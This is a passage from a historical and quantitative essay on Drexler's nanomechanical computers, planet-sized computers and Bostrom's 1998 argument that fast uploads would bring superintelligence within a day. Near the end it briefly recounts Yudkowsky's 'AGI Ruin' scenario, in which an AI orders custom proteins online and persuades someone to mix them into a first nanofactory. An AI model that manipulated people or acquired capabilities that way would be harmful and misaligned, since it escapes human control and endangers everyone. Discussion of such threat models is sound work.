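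Drexler thought heat might keep the machine from running at its top speed, so his worked example runs only a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times more heat. The machine is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels lined with circuits. Cables supply 15 megawatts of electricity, and three tons of water a minute flow through the block and leave boiling hot. Every ten seconds the machine does as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days.

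These figures agree with one another:

- **Power.** Fifteen megawatts divided by a million is 15 watts, a little less than the usual estimate of 20 watts for a human brain.
- **Water.** Three metric tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second. Fifteen megawatts would heat that flow by about 72 degrees, from a warm room to near boiling point.
- **Time.** Ten seconds at a million times normal speed is 2,780 hours of thought. An engineer who worked eight hours every day of the year would put in 2,920 hours, and one with weekends and holidays about 2,000.
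- **Cost.** The machine uses 42 kilowatt-hours in ten seconds. Drexler priced this at about a dollar and the year of engineering at tens of thousands.

Cooling the block is harder but not absurd. If each square centimetre of channel wall passes 100 watts to the water, the block needs 15 square metres of wall. If the channels fill half of a 500-cubic-centimetre block, they would be about 70 micrometres wide, and pushing water through them would take very roughly 70 atmospheres of pressure. Drexler did specify a high-pressure pipe. He admitted in a note that the picture was slightly silly, since anyone able to build such a block could cool it by better means than water.

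### Energy per operation in 1986 and 1992

Drexler's example assumes that the machine uses as much energy for each operation as the brain does. He wrote in a note that this might be pessimistic, because neurons use more than a billion electron-volts each time they fire, while he calculated that a tiny mechanical relay could switch using less than a hundred. The example does not rely on the claim that molecular computers would use almost no energy, which became central only with the later designs.

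Merkle's estimates can be used to compare the mug with rod logic. In *Brain limits*, the online version of his 1989 article, he multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. At 15 watts, the brain would use 1.5 × 10^-15 joules per operation, about half a million times the Landauer limit. The benchmark processor uses one twenty-fifth as much energy per instruction, so a rod-logic machine would use more energy than the brain if its program needed more than 25 instructions to imitate one synapse operation.

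Merkle's second method gives a comparison more favourable to rod logic. He estimated that each nerve fibre leaving the eye carries the result of about 100 analogue additions, repeated 100 times a second. With a million such fibres, the retina performs 10^10 additions per second, and scaling this up to the whole brain gives a figure near the bottom of his range. At 10^14 operations per second, the brain would use 2,500 times as much energy per operation as the processor uses per instruction.

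A later essay, *Brain Efficiency*, disputes the idea that neurons waste energy. It estimates that the brain's signalling uses at most about ten times the physical minimum for wiring with the brain's layout. Drexler's device would have a different layout, however. If the energy of a signal is proportional to the distance it travels, wires a tenth as long would save another factor of ten. Together, the two savings would reduce the mug's 15 megawatts to about 150 kilowatts for signalling, which is still substantial.

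### The sugar-cube computer

By the late 1990s the example had shrunk from a mug to a sugar cube. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the extropian list, credited Drexler with a sketch of a mechanical computer that size and a million times as powerful as a human brain. The benchmark processor can be used to check this claim. The table assumes that the processors are packed without gaps, run at full speed, and do one brain operation per instruction.

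| Assumed speed of a brain, in operations per second | Processors needed | Power | Edge of a solid cube | Brain-equivalents in a cubic centimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Bostrom's low figure) | 10^5 | 6 milliwatts | 19 micrometres | 160 million |
| 10^16 (Merkle's synapse count) | 10^7 | 0.6 watts | 86 micrometres | 1.6 million |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's high figure) | 10^8 | 6 watts | 190 micrometres | 160,000 |

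A cubic centimetre holds about 1.6 × 10^13 processors, which would execute 1.6 × 10^22 instructions per second. The figure of a million brains is therefore about right if a brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, but the range of estimates for the brain makes the result uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

The cube would also release 940 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 300 electric kettles. Its six faces could shed only 60 kilowatts, even with Drexler's branching coolant pipes. The same processors could run at full speed if they were spread into a sheet 7 centimetres square and 0.2 millimetres thick, which would have enough surface to shed the heat. Alternatively, the cube could run at about 12 percent of its full rate, because each instruction uses less energy at lower speeds. It would then execute 1.8 × 10^21 instructions per second, equivalent to 180,000 brains by Merkle's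 synapse count.

The calculation also leaves out most of the memory. The cube's registers hold 1.6 × 10^17 bits. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec estimated that less than 10^15 bits would encode the equivalent of a human brain. The registers could easily hold one such mind, but a million different minds would need up to 10^21 bits. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a density of about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre for mechanical memory made of rods, and at that density the million minds would need up to 100 more sugar cubes. A proposed molecular tape is a thousand times denser and would need only a tenth of a cube, but a computer would have to wind through it to reach a given piece of data.

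Wiring is a more serious problem for a single fast mind. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measured the delay in any thinking system with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

A signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses the brain's 0.1 metres in about a millisecond. A neuron's cycle takes about as long, so S, the crossing time divided by the cycle time, is about 1. Mechanical signals travel no faster than sound, about 17 kilometres per second in diamond, and take 0.6 microseconds to cross a one-centimetre cube. At a nanosecond per cycle, S is nearly 600. A mind that needs the brain's balance between processing and communication could run only about 1,700 times faster than a person on such a machine, however many instructions its processors executed. A millionfold speedup would require electrical or optical links between distant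 parts of the cube, which the benchmark design doesn't include. Drexler's 1986 device avoided the problem because its fast signals were electronic.

The last omission is that imitating one synaptic operation may take many instructions. A processor has to fetch the synapse's strength, combine it with the incoming signal, and store the result. If this takes 100 instructions, the cube at full speed equals 16,000 of Merkle's brains instead of 1.6 million. Better programs might need far fewer operations than the brain does, but nobody in the 1990s could say how many.

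### Computers the size of planets and stars

Some extropians extended the same arithmetic to much larger machines. Moravec had already imagined a solar system in which every few atoms stored a bit. He counted about 10^56 atoms and allowed 10^18 bits for each person, including a simulated body and surroundings. At ten atoms per bit, there would be room for about 10^37 people. The calculation covers only storage, not the energy needed to run anything.

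The planet-sized version became known as a "Jupiter brain". Anders Sandberg, then a Swedish doctoral student in computational neuroscience, credited the name to Perry Metzger, another member of the list. In August 1999 Sandberg traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter into a computer that would run many copies of himself.

Robert Bradbury, a programmer who had founded a company to study ageing, argued in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that a planet was the wrong shape for a computer. He objected that an object the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. The first objection is correct, because a sphere as large as Jupiter that radiated 10^26 watts would have a surface temperature of about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice that of the Sun.

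His alternative was a swarm of computers surrounding a star in nested shells, which he named after Russian matryoshka dolls. Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) describes it using the star's whole output, about 10^26 watts, and all the useful building material of a solar system, about 10^26 kilograms. The paper carries a notice that it had not been peer reviewed. In a message of December 1999, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, he wrote that each shell would orbit as close to the star as its material could withstand, to keep signal delays short. The innermost shells would use heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide. He doubted that diamond-like rod logic was the best choice for every layer, and he expected shortages of some elements to limit others.

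Bradbury put the capacity of such a machine at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion times that of all humanity. At the benchmark processor's efficiency, 10^26 watts would support 1.7 × 10^42 instructions per second. With six billion people, his ratio follows if a brain performs between about 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second, which is around the top of Bostrom's range. Power would limit the machine before matter did. At 10^-16 kilograms each, 10^26 kilograms would make 10^42 benchmark processors, but the star could power only about one in 600 million of them at full speed.

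Sandberg worked out three examples in more detail. The first, Zeus, is a cold planet-sized solid. The second, Uranos, is a swarm around a Sun-like star, as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. The third, Chronos, is a ball of matter denser than an atomic nucleus, made by collapsing a cluster of stars.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | About 100 km |
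| Mass, in kilograms | 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^35 |
| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K | About 10^9 K |
| Power, in watts | 10^10 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^39 |
| Memory, in bits (upper limit) | 10^47 | 10^52 | 5 × 10^61 |
| Operations per second | 10^49 | 10^51 | 10^85 |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^53 |

Zeus is nearly all wiring. Sandberg divided its processors into nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in one picosecond, so that each node would have an S of 1. He gave each node 100 links, one of them to a distant part of the sphere. Adding nodes makes the sphere larger and every long link longer, so the volume of wiring grows faster than the volume of nodes. In a sphere the size of Zeus, the wiring takes up 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface.

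Sandberg put the number of nodes in that skin at 5 × 10^37, but his own dimensions allow only 5 × 10^28, a billion times fewer. With one processor per node and one operation per picosecond, as he assumed, Zeus would perform about 5 × 10^40 operations per second. The figure for Uranos, which is based on the same nodes, falls by the same factor, to about 10^42. But Sandberg also noted that each node could hold a cluster of smaller processors, which would raise both figures.

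Heat limits Zeus even after this correction. At 4 kelvin it can radiate only 10 gigawatts, enough to erase one bit for every 200 million operations. Nearly all of its computing would have to be reversible, and Sandberg expected communication to use much of the energy budget. Conventional rod logic could not be cooled at this size. By his formula, a solid sphere that radiates heat at 1,000 kelvin, and produces as much heat per unit of volume as the benchmark processor, could have a radius of only 0.17 micrometres, which would make it smaller than a single benchmark processor.

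Chronos is much further from established physics. A non-rotating mass of 5 × 10^35 kilograms becomes a black hole if its radius is less than about 740,000 kilometres, and Sandberg's ball has a radius 7,000 times smaller. He relied on rotation to keep it from collapsing and acknowledged that nobody knows whether matter that dense can form the stable structures a computer needs.

None of these machines could run a single mind faster than a small computer could. Sandberg calculated that a humanlike mind, which acts as a whole over about a tenth of a second, could spread over 30,000 kilometres before the speed of light slowed it down. For a mind running a million times faster, the limit is 30 metres. His later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, treats delay and heat as the main constraints on such machines. Any extra capacity in them would have to go into more minds, or into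 one mind whose distant parts worked largely on their own, as Sandberg suggested the lower levels of the human brain already do.

### Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

A faster computer running the same program gets the same answers sooner. Vinge illustrated this in 1993 with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If a brilliant engineer thinks differently from an average one, a million years of average engineering might not produce the brilliant engineer's idea.

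Drexler's claim was narrower than the objection suggests. The machine in his example does an engineer's design work, and he measured its output in engineer-years. In that kind of work, time can replace some talent, because a designer with more time can try more variations and test each one more carefully. He also doubted that developers would stop at the complexity of one human mind. He cited John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who remarked that if one mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds fit in a building. Drexler added that a large power station could run each of them ten thousand times faster than a person. At 15 watts per brain running at human speed, that would take 1.5 gigawatts, which a large power station can supply. But if one mind cannot find a solution, ten thousand copies of it may not find it either, and he gave no argument that numbers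 or speed would produce a new kind of understanding. The objection refutes the broad claim that speed is intelligence, but it mostly does not affect the claim about engineering.

Experiments are a separate difficulty, because a chemical reaction or a fatigue test does not run faster when the person waiting for it thinks faster. For a mind at a million times normal speed, an hour's wait feels like 114 years. Suppose experiments take up a fraction w of a project, and better equipment makes them e times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

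1 / (w/e + (1 − w)/1,000,000)

If experiments made up a tenth of the project's original time and do not get any faster, the project finishes only about ten times faster. If the experiments run a thousand times faster, the project finishes about 9,900 times faster.

Drexler answered that e would be very large. He argued that engineers test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody can calculate exactly where a forged alloy will crack, for example. Parts built to atomic specification would all be alike, so designers could usually calculate how they would behave. When a test was necessary, assemblers could build cell-sized apparatus in minutes, and molecular manipulators could perform a million experiments in a second. A million larger experiments could run at once.

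This answer works well for the design of molecular machines, where the parts are tiny and fast, but less well elsewhere. Running a million trials at once does not help when each trial depends on the result of the last, and no apparatus can show within a day whether a treatment is still safe after twenty years. An accurate simulation of a few thousand atoms would also use computing power that the mind itself needs. The answer also assumes that working assemblers already exist, so it cannot explain how fast minds would speed up the invention of the first ones.

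The largest gap is software. Sandberg excluded it from his paper and warned that limits on learning, complexity and reliability might prove harder to overcome than the physical ones. Drexler's brainlike device was partly a way around the problem, because its builders would copy the brain's structure and would need to know how synapses respond to signals but not how thoughts arise from them. Even so, he said it would behave like a brain only "with the right programming", which in practice means an accurate model of every kind of synapse and a map of how a working brain connects them. In the book's foreword, Minsky suggests another possibility, trillions of tiny processors that compare new descriptions with recorded patterns and learn from past experiments, but he gives it only one sentence and no design.

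Drexler (2006) looked back on the forecast twenty years later, in a letter opening the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He wrote that computer power had grown 10,000-fold since the book first appeared, and that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas".

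## The argument from uploading: superintelligence without new AI software

Uploading means scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. The copy would start with the scanned person's knowledge and abilities, so nobody would have to work out how to write a program that thinks. In September 1998, during the extropian list's discussion of Vinge's singularity, Bostrom combined this idea with Drexler's mechanical computers and called the result "the nanotech-uploading argument". Molecular computers had a much larger part in bringing about superintelligence in this argument than in his published paper.

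### Bostrom's argument step by step

Bostrom posted the argument on 8 September 1998, and it takes up a single paragraph. Its steps are:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, engineers build a general assembler, a molecular machine that can make almost any structure.
2. People use nanotechnology to upload human beings.
3. Nanotechnology also provides computers that can run the uploads at high speed. Bostrom relied here on the sugar-cube computer, with a million times the processing power of a brain.
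4. The best human minds, running on such computers, each experience more than two thousand years in a day. (A million days is 2,738 years.)
5. In that time they "almost certainly" design better computers, such as electronic nanocomputers and quantum computers.
6. They test their designs in a molecular laboratory that they control directly, so they never wait for a human to carry out an experiment.
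7. With enough raw materials, they build themselves larger and faster computers, and machines that collect more raw materials.

Bostrom thought all of this could happen less than 24 hours after the uploads started running. He concluded that the singularity would come no later than uploading, and might come before it.

The argument was meant to avoid the difficulty of writing software more intelligent than a human. An upload has human abilities because it is a copy of a human. Running it faster makes it a weak superintelligence, and Bostrom argued that this is enough, because the uploads can do the remaining design work themselves.

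In the exchange that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) held on the list, Vinge wrote that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments". He also ranked the four outcomes he thought most likely. The second was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. Uploading might avoid that failure, but it was not among the four. He added that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, meaning that the uploads would seem superhuman to the outside world but would not become much greater within themselves.

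### Copying a brain without understanding it

An upload still needs software to calculate how each nerve cell responds to its inputs, but the programmers don't need to know what those responses contribute to a thought. Hanson has compared this to moving an old program to a new computer. An engineer can write an emulator that imitates the old machine's basic instructions, then run the program without understanding it.

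Drexler's brainlike device in *Engines of Creation* relied on the same kind of copying. But he was describing brains in general, and a new device might have to learn everything from infancy, whereas an upload would begin as a trained adult.

Bostrom (1997) suggested in *Predictions from Philosophy?* that advanced nanotechnology could build structural replicas of the best human brains that ran several orders of magnitude faster, and he thought it would be relatively easy to add neurons and connections. In the 1998 argument, the uploads run on general-purpose computers, which makes them easier to copy and to move to better hardware.

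Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI who later helped found the Singularity Institute, doubted that anyone could easily improve a copied brain. Two days after Bostrom's post, he wrote that it is easier to design a new mind than to untangle an evolved one. Somebody would have to work out what the brain does and how, and then program it deliberately. If he was right, copying a brain only postpones the software problem until the uploads try to become more than fast humans. This objection doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, because his uploads improve their computers, not their own minds.

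### Scanning

Bostrom did not say how nanotechnology would read a brain. The best-known scenario at the time came from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which *Pattern Identity* summarises. A robot surgeon opens the skull of an anaesthetised patient and rests a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain. It scans the first few millimetres and builds a three-dimensional chemical map. A computer then simulates that layer, the surgeon removes the tissue, and the process repeats on the next layer. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes methods that slice up a preserved brain from methods in which tiny machines enter a living one and gradually replace its neurons.

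List members disagreed about whether scanning needs nanotechnology. In April 1998 Dan Clemmensen pointed out that many proposed methods used it to read the state of the brain, and that anyone who expected uploading to come before nanotechnology would have to find another way. Yudkowsky thought uploading required nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would already have reduced the Earth to "a boiling puddle of goo". Peter McCluskey replied that Merkle had a fairly convincing sketch of how to do it with almost no new technology, and that the main thing missing was money.

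In 1989, Merkle proposed cutting a preserved brain into thin slices, photographing them with electron microscopes and having computers trace the cells. He concluded, as quoted in a 1999 post to the list, that researchers could determine the structure of a human brain with about a billion dollars, specially designed hardware and the conventional technology of 10 to 20 years later. Moravec was less hopeful. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he called the direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining working brains is tedious.

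Merkle was right about the method, but his date was far too early. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, made from electron-microscope images of thin slices. The fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. In the same year another group published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, made from images that took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 × 10^15 bytes). A whole human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning all of it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 × 10^21 bytes.

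If conventional microscopes can eventually scan a brain in enough detail for uploading, the argument depends on assemblers only for the fast computers and the laboratory. But an upload on an ordinary computer might run no faster than a person, in which case it would not be a superintelligence even in the weak sense.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain before they could build human-level AI. His answer depended mainly on cheap copying. Uploads would reproduce quickly, and their numbers would push wages down even as total wealth grew. He expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads, but his forecast did not require any of them to think for two thousand years in a day. *Pattern Identity* quotes a passage in which he imagines uploads living among tiny trees, under an artificial sun that rises and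 sets 260 times a day. At that speed an upload would experience less than nine months per outside day.

### How much detail a copy needs

Uploading a brain requires more than its wiring diagram. In 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* appeared, biologists published the wiring of a small worm's nervous system, which has only 302 neurons. For decades afterwards, nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the diagram alone. The diagram omits much of what matters, such as the strength of each connection and the effects of chemicals that spread between cells.

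The more of this detail a program includes, the more computing power it needs and the more slowly the upload runs. Bostrom's published paper gives two levels of detail, and its 2005 postscript gives a third, taken from the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. That project planned to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a machine that could perform 22.8 × 10^12 floating-point operations per second. Bostrom put the equivalent for a whole brain at about 2 × 10^19. But with the 10^11 neurons he assumed elsewhere in the paper, the figure is about ten times higher, 2.3 × 10^20.

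The table shows how fast one upload could run on the sugar-cube computer at its full rate of 1.6 × 10^22 instructions per second, if one instruction does the work of one operation.

| What the program models | Operations per second for one brain | Speed of the upload | Time it experiences in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 1,000 neurons, simplified | 10^14 | 160 million times human speed | 440,000 years |
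| Each neuron, simplified | 10^17 | 160,000 times | 440 years |
| Each neuron in detail, as in Blue Brain | 2.3 × 10^20 | 70 times | 70 days |

People who copy a brain without understanding it cannot use the method in the first row, because replacing a thousand neurons with a simpler program requires knowing what the group does. Bostrom acknowledged in the paper that this method might become possible only after human-level AI existed. Without knowing what the neurons do, an uploader has to use one of the slower methods, neither of which reaches the two thousand years a day in the 1998 post.

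These speeds are also too high for the actual cube. Overheating would reduce them all by a factor of about nine. In a computer made entirely of rod logic, the time signals take to cross the cube would limit a single mind to about 1,700 times human speed, or 4.7 years of experience a day. At that speed, two thousand years of thought would take about 14 months.

Bryan Moss, another list member, objected two days after Bostrom's post that chaos seems to play an important role in the brain and that computers have difficulty simulating chaotic systems. In a chaotic system, a small error ε grows with time roughly as

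error = ε × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast nearby states move apart. Making the simulation ten times more accurate delays the divergence only by a fixed time, ln 10/λ, so an upload would soon stop matching what the original brain would have done. But it doesn't need to match. A weather model loses track of the real weather after a couple of weeks and still produces realistic storms. In the same way, an upload of a physicist could have different thoughts from the original and still be good at physics. Moss had a better point when he suggested that a mind might need a very different kind of computer, perhaps an analogue one, which might not speed up in the same way.

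### What the uploads could do in a day

Moss also asked how many uploads the plan would need. He guessed that one person with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a society, because communication matters as well as thought. The sugar-cube computer cannot run a society at full speed, because its million brain-equivalents can run either one upload a million times faster than a person or a thousand uploads a thousand times faster. Each of the thousand would experience only 2.7 years in a day. Bostrom's plan to give several great minds two thousand years each requires a cube for each mind, which is a small addition if assemblers can make the cubes cheaply.

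A lone fast mind would also have trouble with the outside world, which would seem almost motionless to it. Bostrom acknowledged this in a footnote to *Predictions from Philosophy?*, writing that simply speeding up a copied brain and leaving it in an ordinary environment would not work, though he thought there were better ways. The likely remedy is a simulated environment that runs at the same speed as the upload.

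Experiments would slow this plan less than most others, because the uploads would be designing molecular machines, which a molecular laboratory can test quickly. But people would first have to build and equip that laboratory at human speed. Quantum computing, one of the two improvements Bostrom named, is also doubtful, since it offers no large general speed-up for simulating a brain.

Energy could be a tighter limit than raw materials. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described an assembler that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. In less than a day, its descendants would weigh a ton. A metric ton of his benchmark processors would contain 10^19 of them, and running them all at full speed would take 600 gigawatts, more than a third of the world's average electricity output in 1998. The uploads could run most of the processors slowly or wait for new power stations, but either way their computing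 power would grow more slowly than their stock of machinery.

Hanson raised broader doubts about rapid growth in the same weeks, though he was discussing Vinge's claims. He noted that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become much faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy, growth at current rates would mean a doubling about every two years. He added that societies have always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

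Bostrom's uploads would partly escape that last limit, because they own their laboratory and don't have to persuade anyone to adopt their inventions. They would still depend on the outside economy until they could produce everything they needed.

Hanson never answered the uploading argument. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping for a better critical examination of it, and that 13 did. On 11 September he wrote that he had not addressed Bostrom's analysis because Vinge "explicitly disavows it". Five days later Vinge said he did not think he had dismissed the analysis. By then the discussion had moved on, and later that month Hanson was still asking why he could find no coherent published analysis in favour of explosive growth.

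### The dependence on assemblers

Bostrom gave no reason for expecting an assembler in the first half of the century, and by his own rule, a study of physical feasibility cannot show when one will be built. If assemblers prove too hard to build, the argument fails at its first step, unless brains can be scanned with ordinary microscopes and the uploads run slowly.

Even a working assembler would not lead straight to uploads. In his comments on Vinge, Bostrom wrote that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines would remain a huge task. He expected several years to pass before nanotechnology made most goods. Designing a brain scanner and accurately modeling every type of neuron are problems of the same kind, and humans would have to solve them without superintelligent help before the 24 hours in his argument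 could begin.

He also did not think uploading was the most likely route. He expected that, given powerful enough hardware, researchers using methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms could create superintelligence fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. Uploading was the alternative if the software turned out to be very hard to write. Hanson later gave a reason to think it would be. In a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, he reported that AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience typically thought their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities in that time. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. The estimates predate large language models, so they are a poor guide to later progress.

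### The published paper and its postscripts

Bostrom revised *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in October 1998, less than seven weeks after his post, but did not add the uploading argument. The paper's forecast dates are based on ordinary trends in computer hardware. To create the software, researchers would discover the brain's learning rules and initial structure, build an artificial network along the same lines, and teach it much as people teach a child.

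Bostrom tried to show that this approach might require only a limited understanding of the brain. He argued that most of the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose mechanism. When experimenters rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who are blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the cortex specialises mainly through experience, researchers have less inborn structure to reproduce. He also thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

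Machine intelligence also speeds up more gradually in the paper than in the post. In the paper, an AI at human level would think twice as fast after each doubling of hardware speed, so it would become a weak superintelligence after a few doublings. A millionfold increase would take 20 doublings, or 20 to 30 years at Bostrom's rates, whereas the uploads in the post start with that advantage.

The route in the paper does not depend on an assembler, and the route in the post does not depend on a theory of how the brain learns. Both assume that an ordinary computer can do what a brain does, but otherwise either could fail without affecting the other.

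Bostrom added uploading to the paper in a postscript dated 30 October 2005. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology, which in its mature form could make uploading possible, had "begun to pick up steam" and was attracting more funding and attention. An upload on a fast computer would be weakly superintelligent, and it might then be possible to improve its structure until it surpassed humans in quality as well as speed. Improving its structure requires the kind of understanding that the 1998 argument had tried to do without. The growth in funding was weak evidence for assemblers, since most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics with nanoscale features.

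The postscript says little about general AI, except that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough. Blue Brain was supposed to provide firmer evidence on brain simulation. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The simulation tested some of the project's biological models, but a fragment of cortex doesn't perform any task that could be used to judge its intelligence.

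Bostrom opened the paper by promising to outline "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the century. In a postscript of 12 March 2008, he clarified that there could also be a case against it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he had put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years, by about 2037, at more than 50 percent. The two statements are compatible only if he thought the chance would reach 50 percent between 2033 and 2037. More probably, he had become somewhat more cautious, though he did not say so.

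### Which would come first

In 1997 Bostrom thought that superhuman AI and advanced nanotechnology would each lead quickly to the other. A superintelligence could work out how to build molecular machines, and molecular machines could build fast replicas of brains. Which came first would therefore make little difference to when both existed.

Nanotechnologists often discussed whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. *Nanotech and AI*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes this as a perennial question at the institute's meetings since its first conference. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had expected automated design systems to help engineers create nanosystems too complex for human designers. The design systems didn't need human-level minds, so some AI could come before assemblers and full machine intelligence after them. Clemmensen expected nanotechnology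 before uploading, unless a superintelligence emerged unexpectedly from the internet. It might then complete both so quickly that they would seem to arrive together.

In 1998 Bostrom's uploading argument treated molecular manufacturing, very powerful computers and uploading as the means of reaching superintelligence. By 2003 he was emphasising the opposite order. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) lists mature molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop, and includes very powerful computers and uploading among its applications.

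He also argued that this order would be safer. Advanced nanotechnology could be used in war or terrorism, and superintelligence would be dangerous if its designers gave it the wrong goals. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with the other. Let N be the chance of surviving nanotechnology, S the chance of surviving superintelligence if it comes first, and S′ the chance if it comes later. Superintelligence first is safer when

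S > N × S′

If N is 80 percent, waiting is better only if it makes superintelligence at least 25 percent more likely to go well. Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which assumes that waiting would not improve the odds that much. He did not estimate how much more safely people might build it with extra decades to prepare.

Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion earlier and put it more strongly. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a post to the list, announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The essay's best-known passage, which Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes, supposes that computing speed doubles for every two years of research. Once AIs at human level do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think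 twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

On these assumptions, speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits and manufacturing time would constrain the speedup long before then. If every new generation of chips takes at least six months to build, no doubling can take less than six months, however fast the researchers think. Bostrom's uploads avoid this delay because assemblers speed up manufacturing too.

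At first Yudkowsky presented nanotechnology as one way to reach greater intelligence. In *Nanotechnology* (1996), written ten days after he announced the essay, he told someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune* magazine that its power to enhance intelligence mattered far more than the material wealth it promised. By January 1999 he saw it mainly as a threat. He called it a "wild card" and wrote that its first uses would be entirely destructive. Billy Brown, another list member, replied that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to prevent such a disaster.

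*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes Yudkowsky's forecasts from this period. He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 and a self-improving AI most realistically in 2020, and he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of survival. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out what people would have to do to reach the Singularity sooner through self-improving AI.

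In July 2000, in a discussion titled "No nanotech before AI", Yudkowsky considered a slower path for nanotechnology, in which engineers might at first have to supervise the assembly of anything complicated. Materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except nanocomputers. At a million dollars a gram, the 100 million benchmark processors needed for 10^17 operations per second, the top of the range for the brain in Bostrom's 1998 paper, would weigh 10 micrograms and cost about $10. Brain-scale hardware could therefore be among the first affordable products of nanotechnology, long before it made ordinary goods cheap.

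Yudkowsky has since reversed his advice about speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and call for an international halt to its development. He still expects that a superintelligence could build molecular machines. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described an AI that orders custom-made proteins over the internet and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a simple first factory, which builds more advanced nanomachines.

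## Why nanomechanical computers have not been built

Drexler's processors, Bostrom's fast uploads and the planet-sized computers all depend on assemblers, machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where a design requires them. When Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, he expected assemblers within about 30 years, according to the forum post *Drexler's nanotech forecast*. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology for about 2025. Both dates have passed, and nobody has built an assembler or even one interlock of a rod-logic computer. The largest reported carbon pattern made with tools like those Drexler described contains 18 atoms.

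### What it would take to make one processor

Drexler's benchmark processor would have a million interlocks and, if it were mostly carbon, about 5 billion atoms. Each interlock would account for 1,000 to 3,000 of them. Nearly all the atoms would have to be in the right place, because one stray or missing atom could jam a rod.

Chemists already make large molecules with every atom in place by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. This works when the site that should react differs chemically from the others. A block of diamond has thousands of identical sites on its surface, and a molecule drifting in from a solution could react with any of them. In mechanosynthesis, a machine positions the reacting parts, so it can select a site by its location. The machine presses a tool carrying a small reactive fragment against the site until a bond forms, then pulls the tool away. If the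 fragment's bond to the tool breaks before its new bond to the surface does, the fragment stays on the surface.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's plan for large-scale manufacturing. A computer-controlled arm would perform about a million operations a second, with one error in a trillion. A desktop factory would have ten stages, each using larger machines to join bigger blocks than the stage before. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products an hour, which could include a copy of itself. At that rate, it could make 10^16 benchmark processors an hour.

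The error rate matters as much as the speed. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance that n operations all succeed is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

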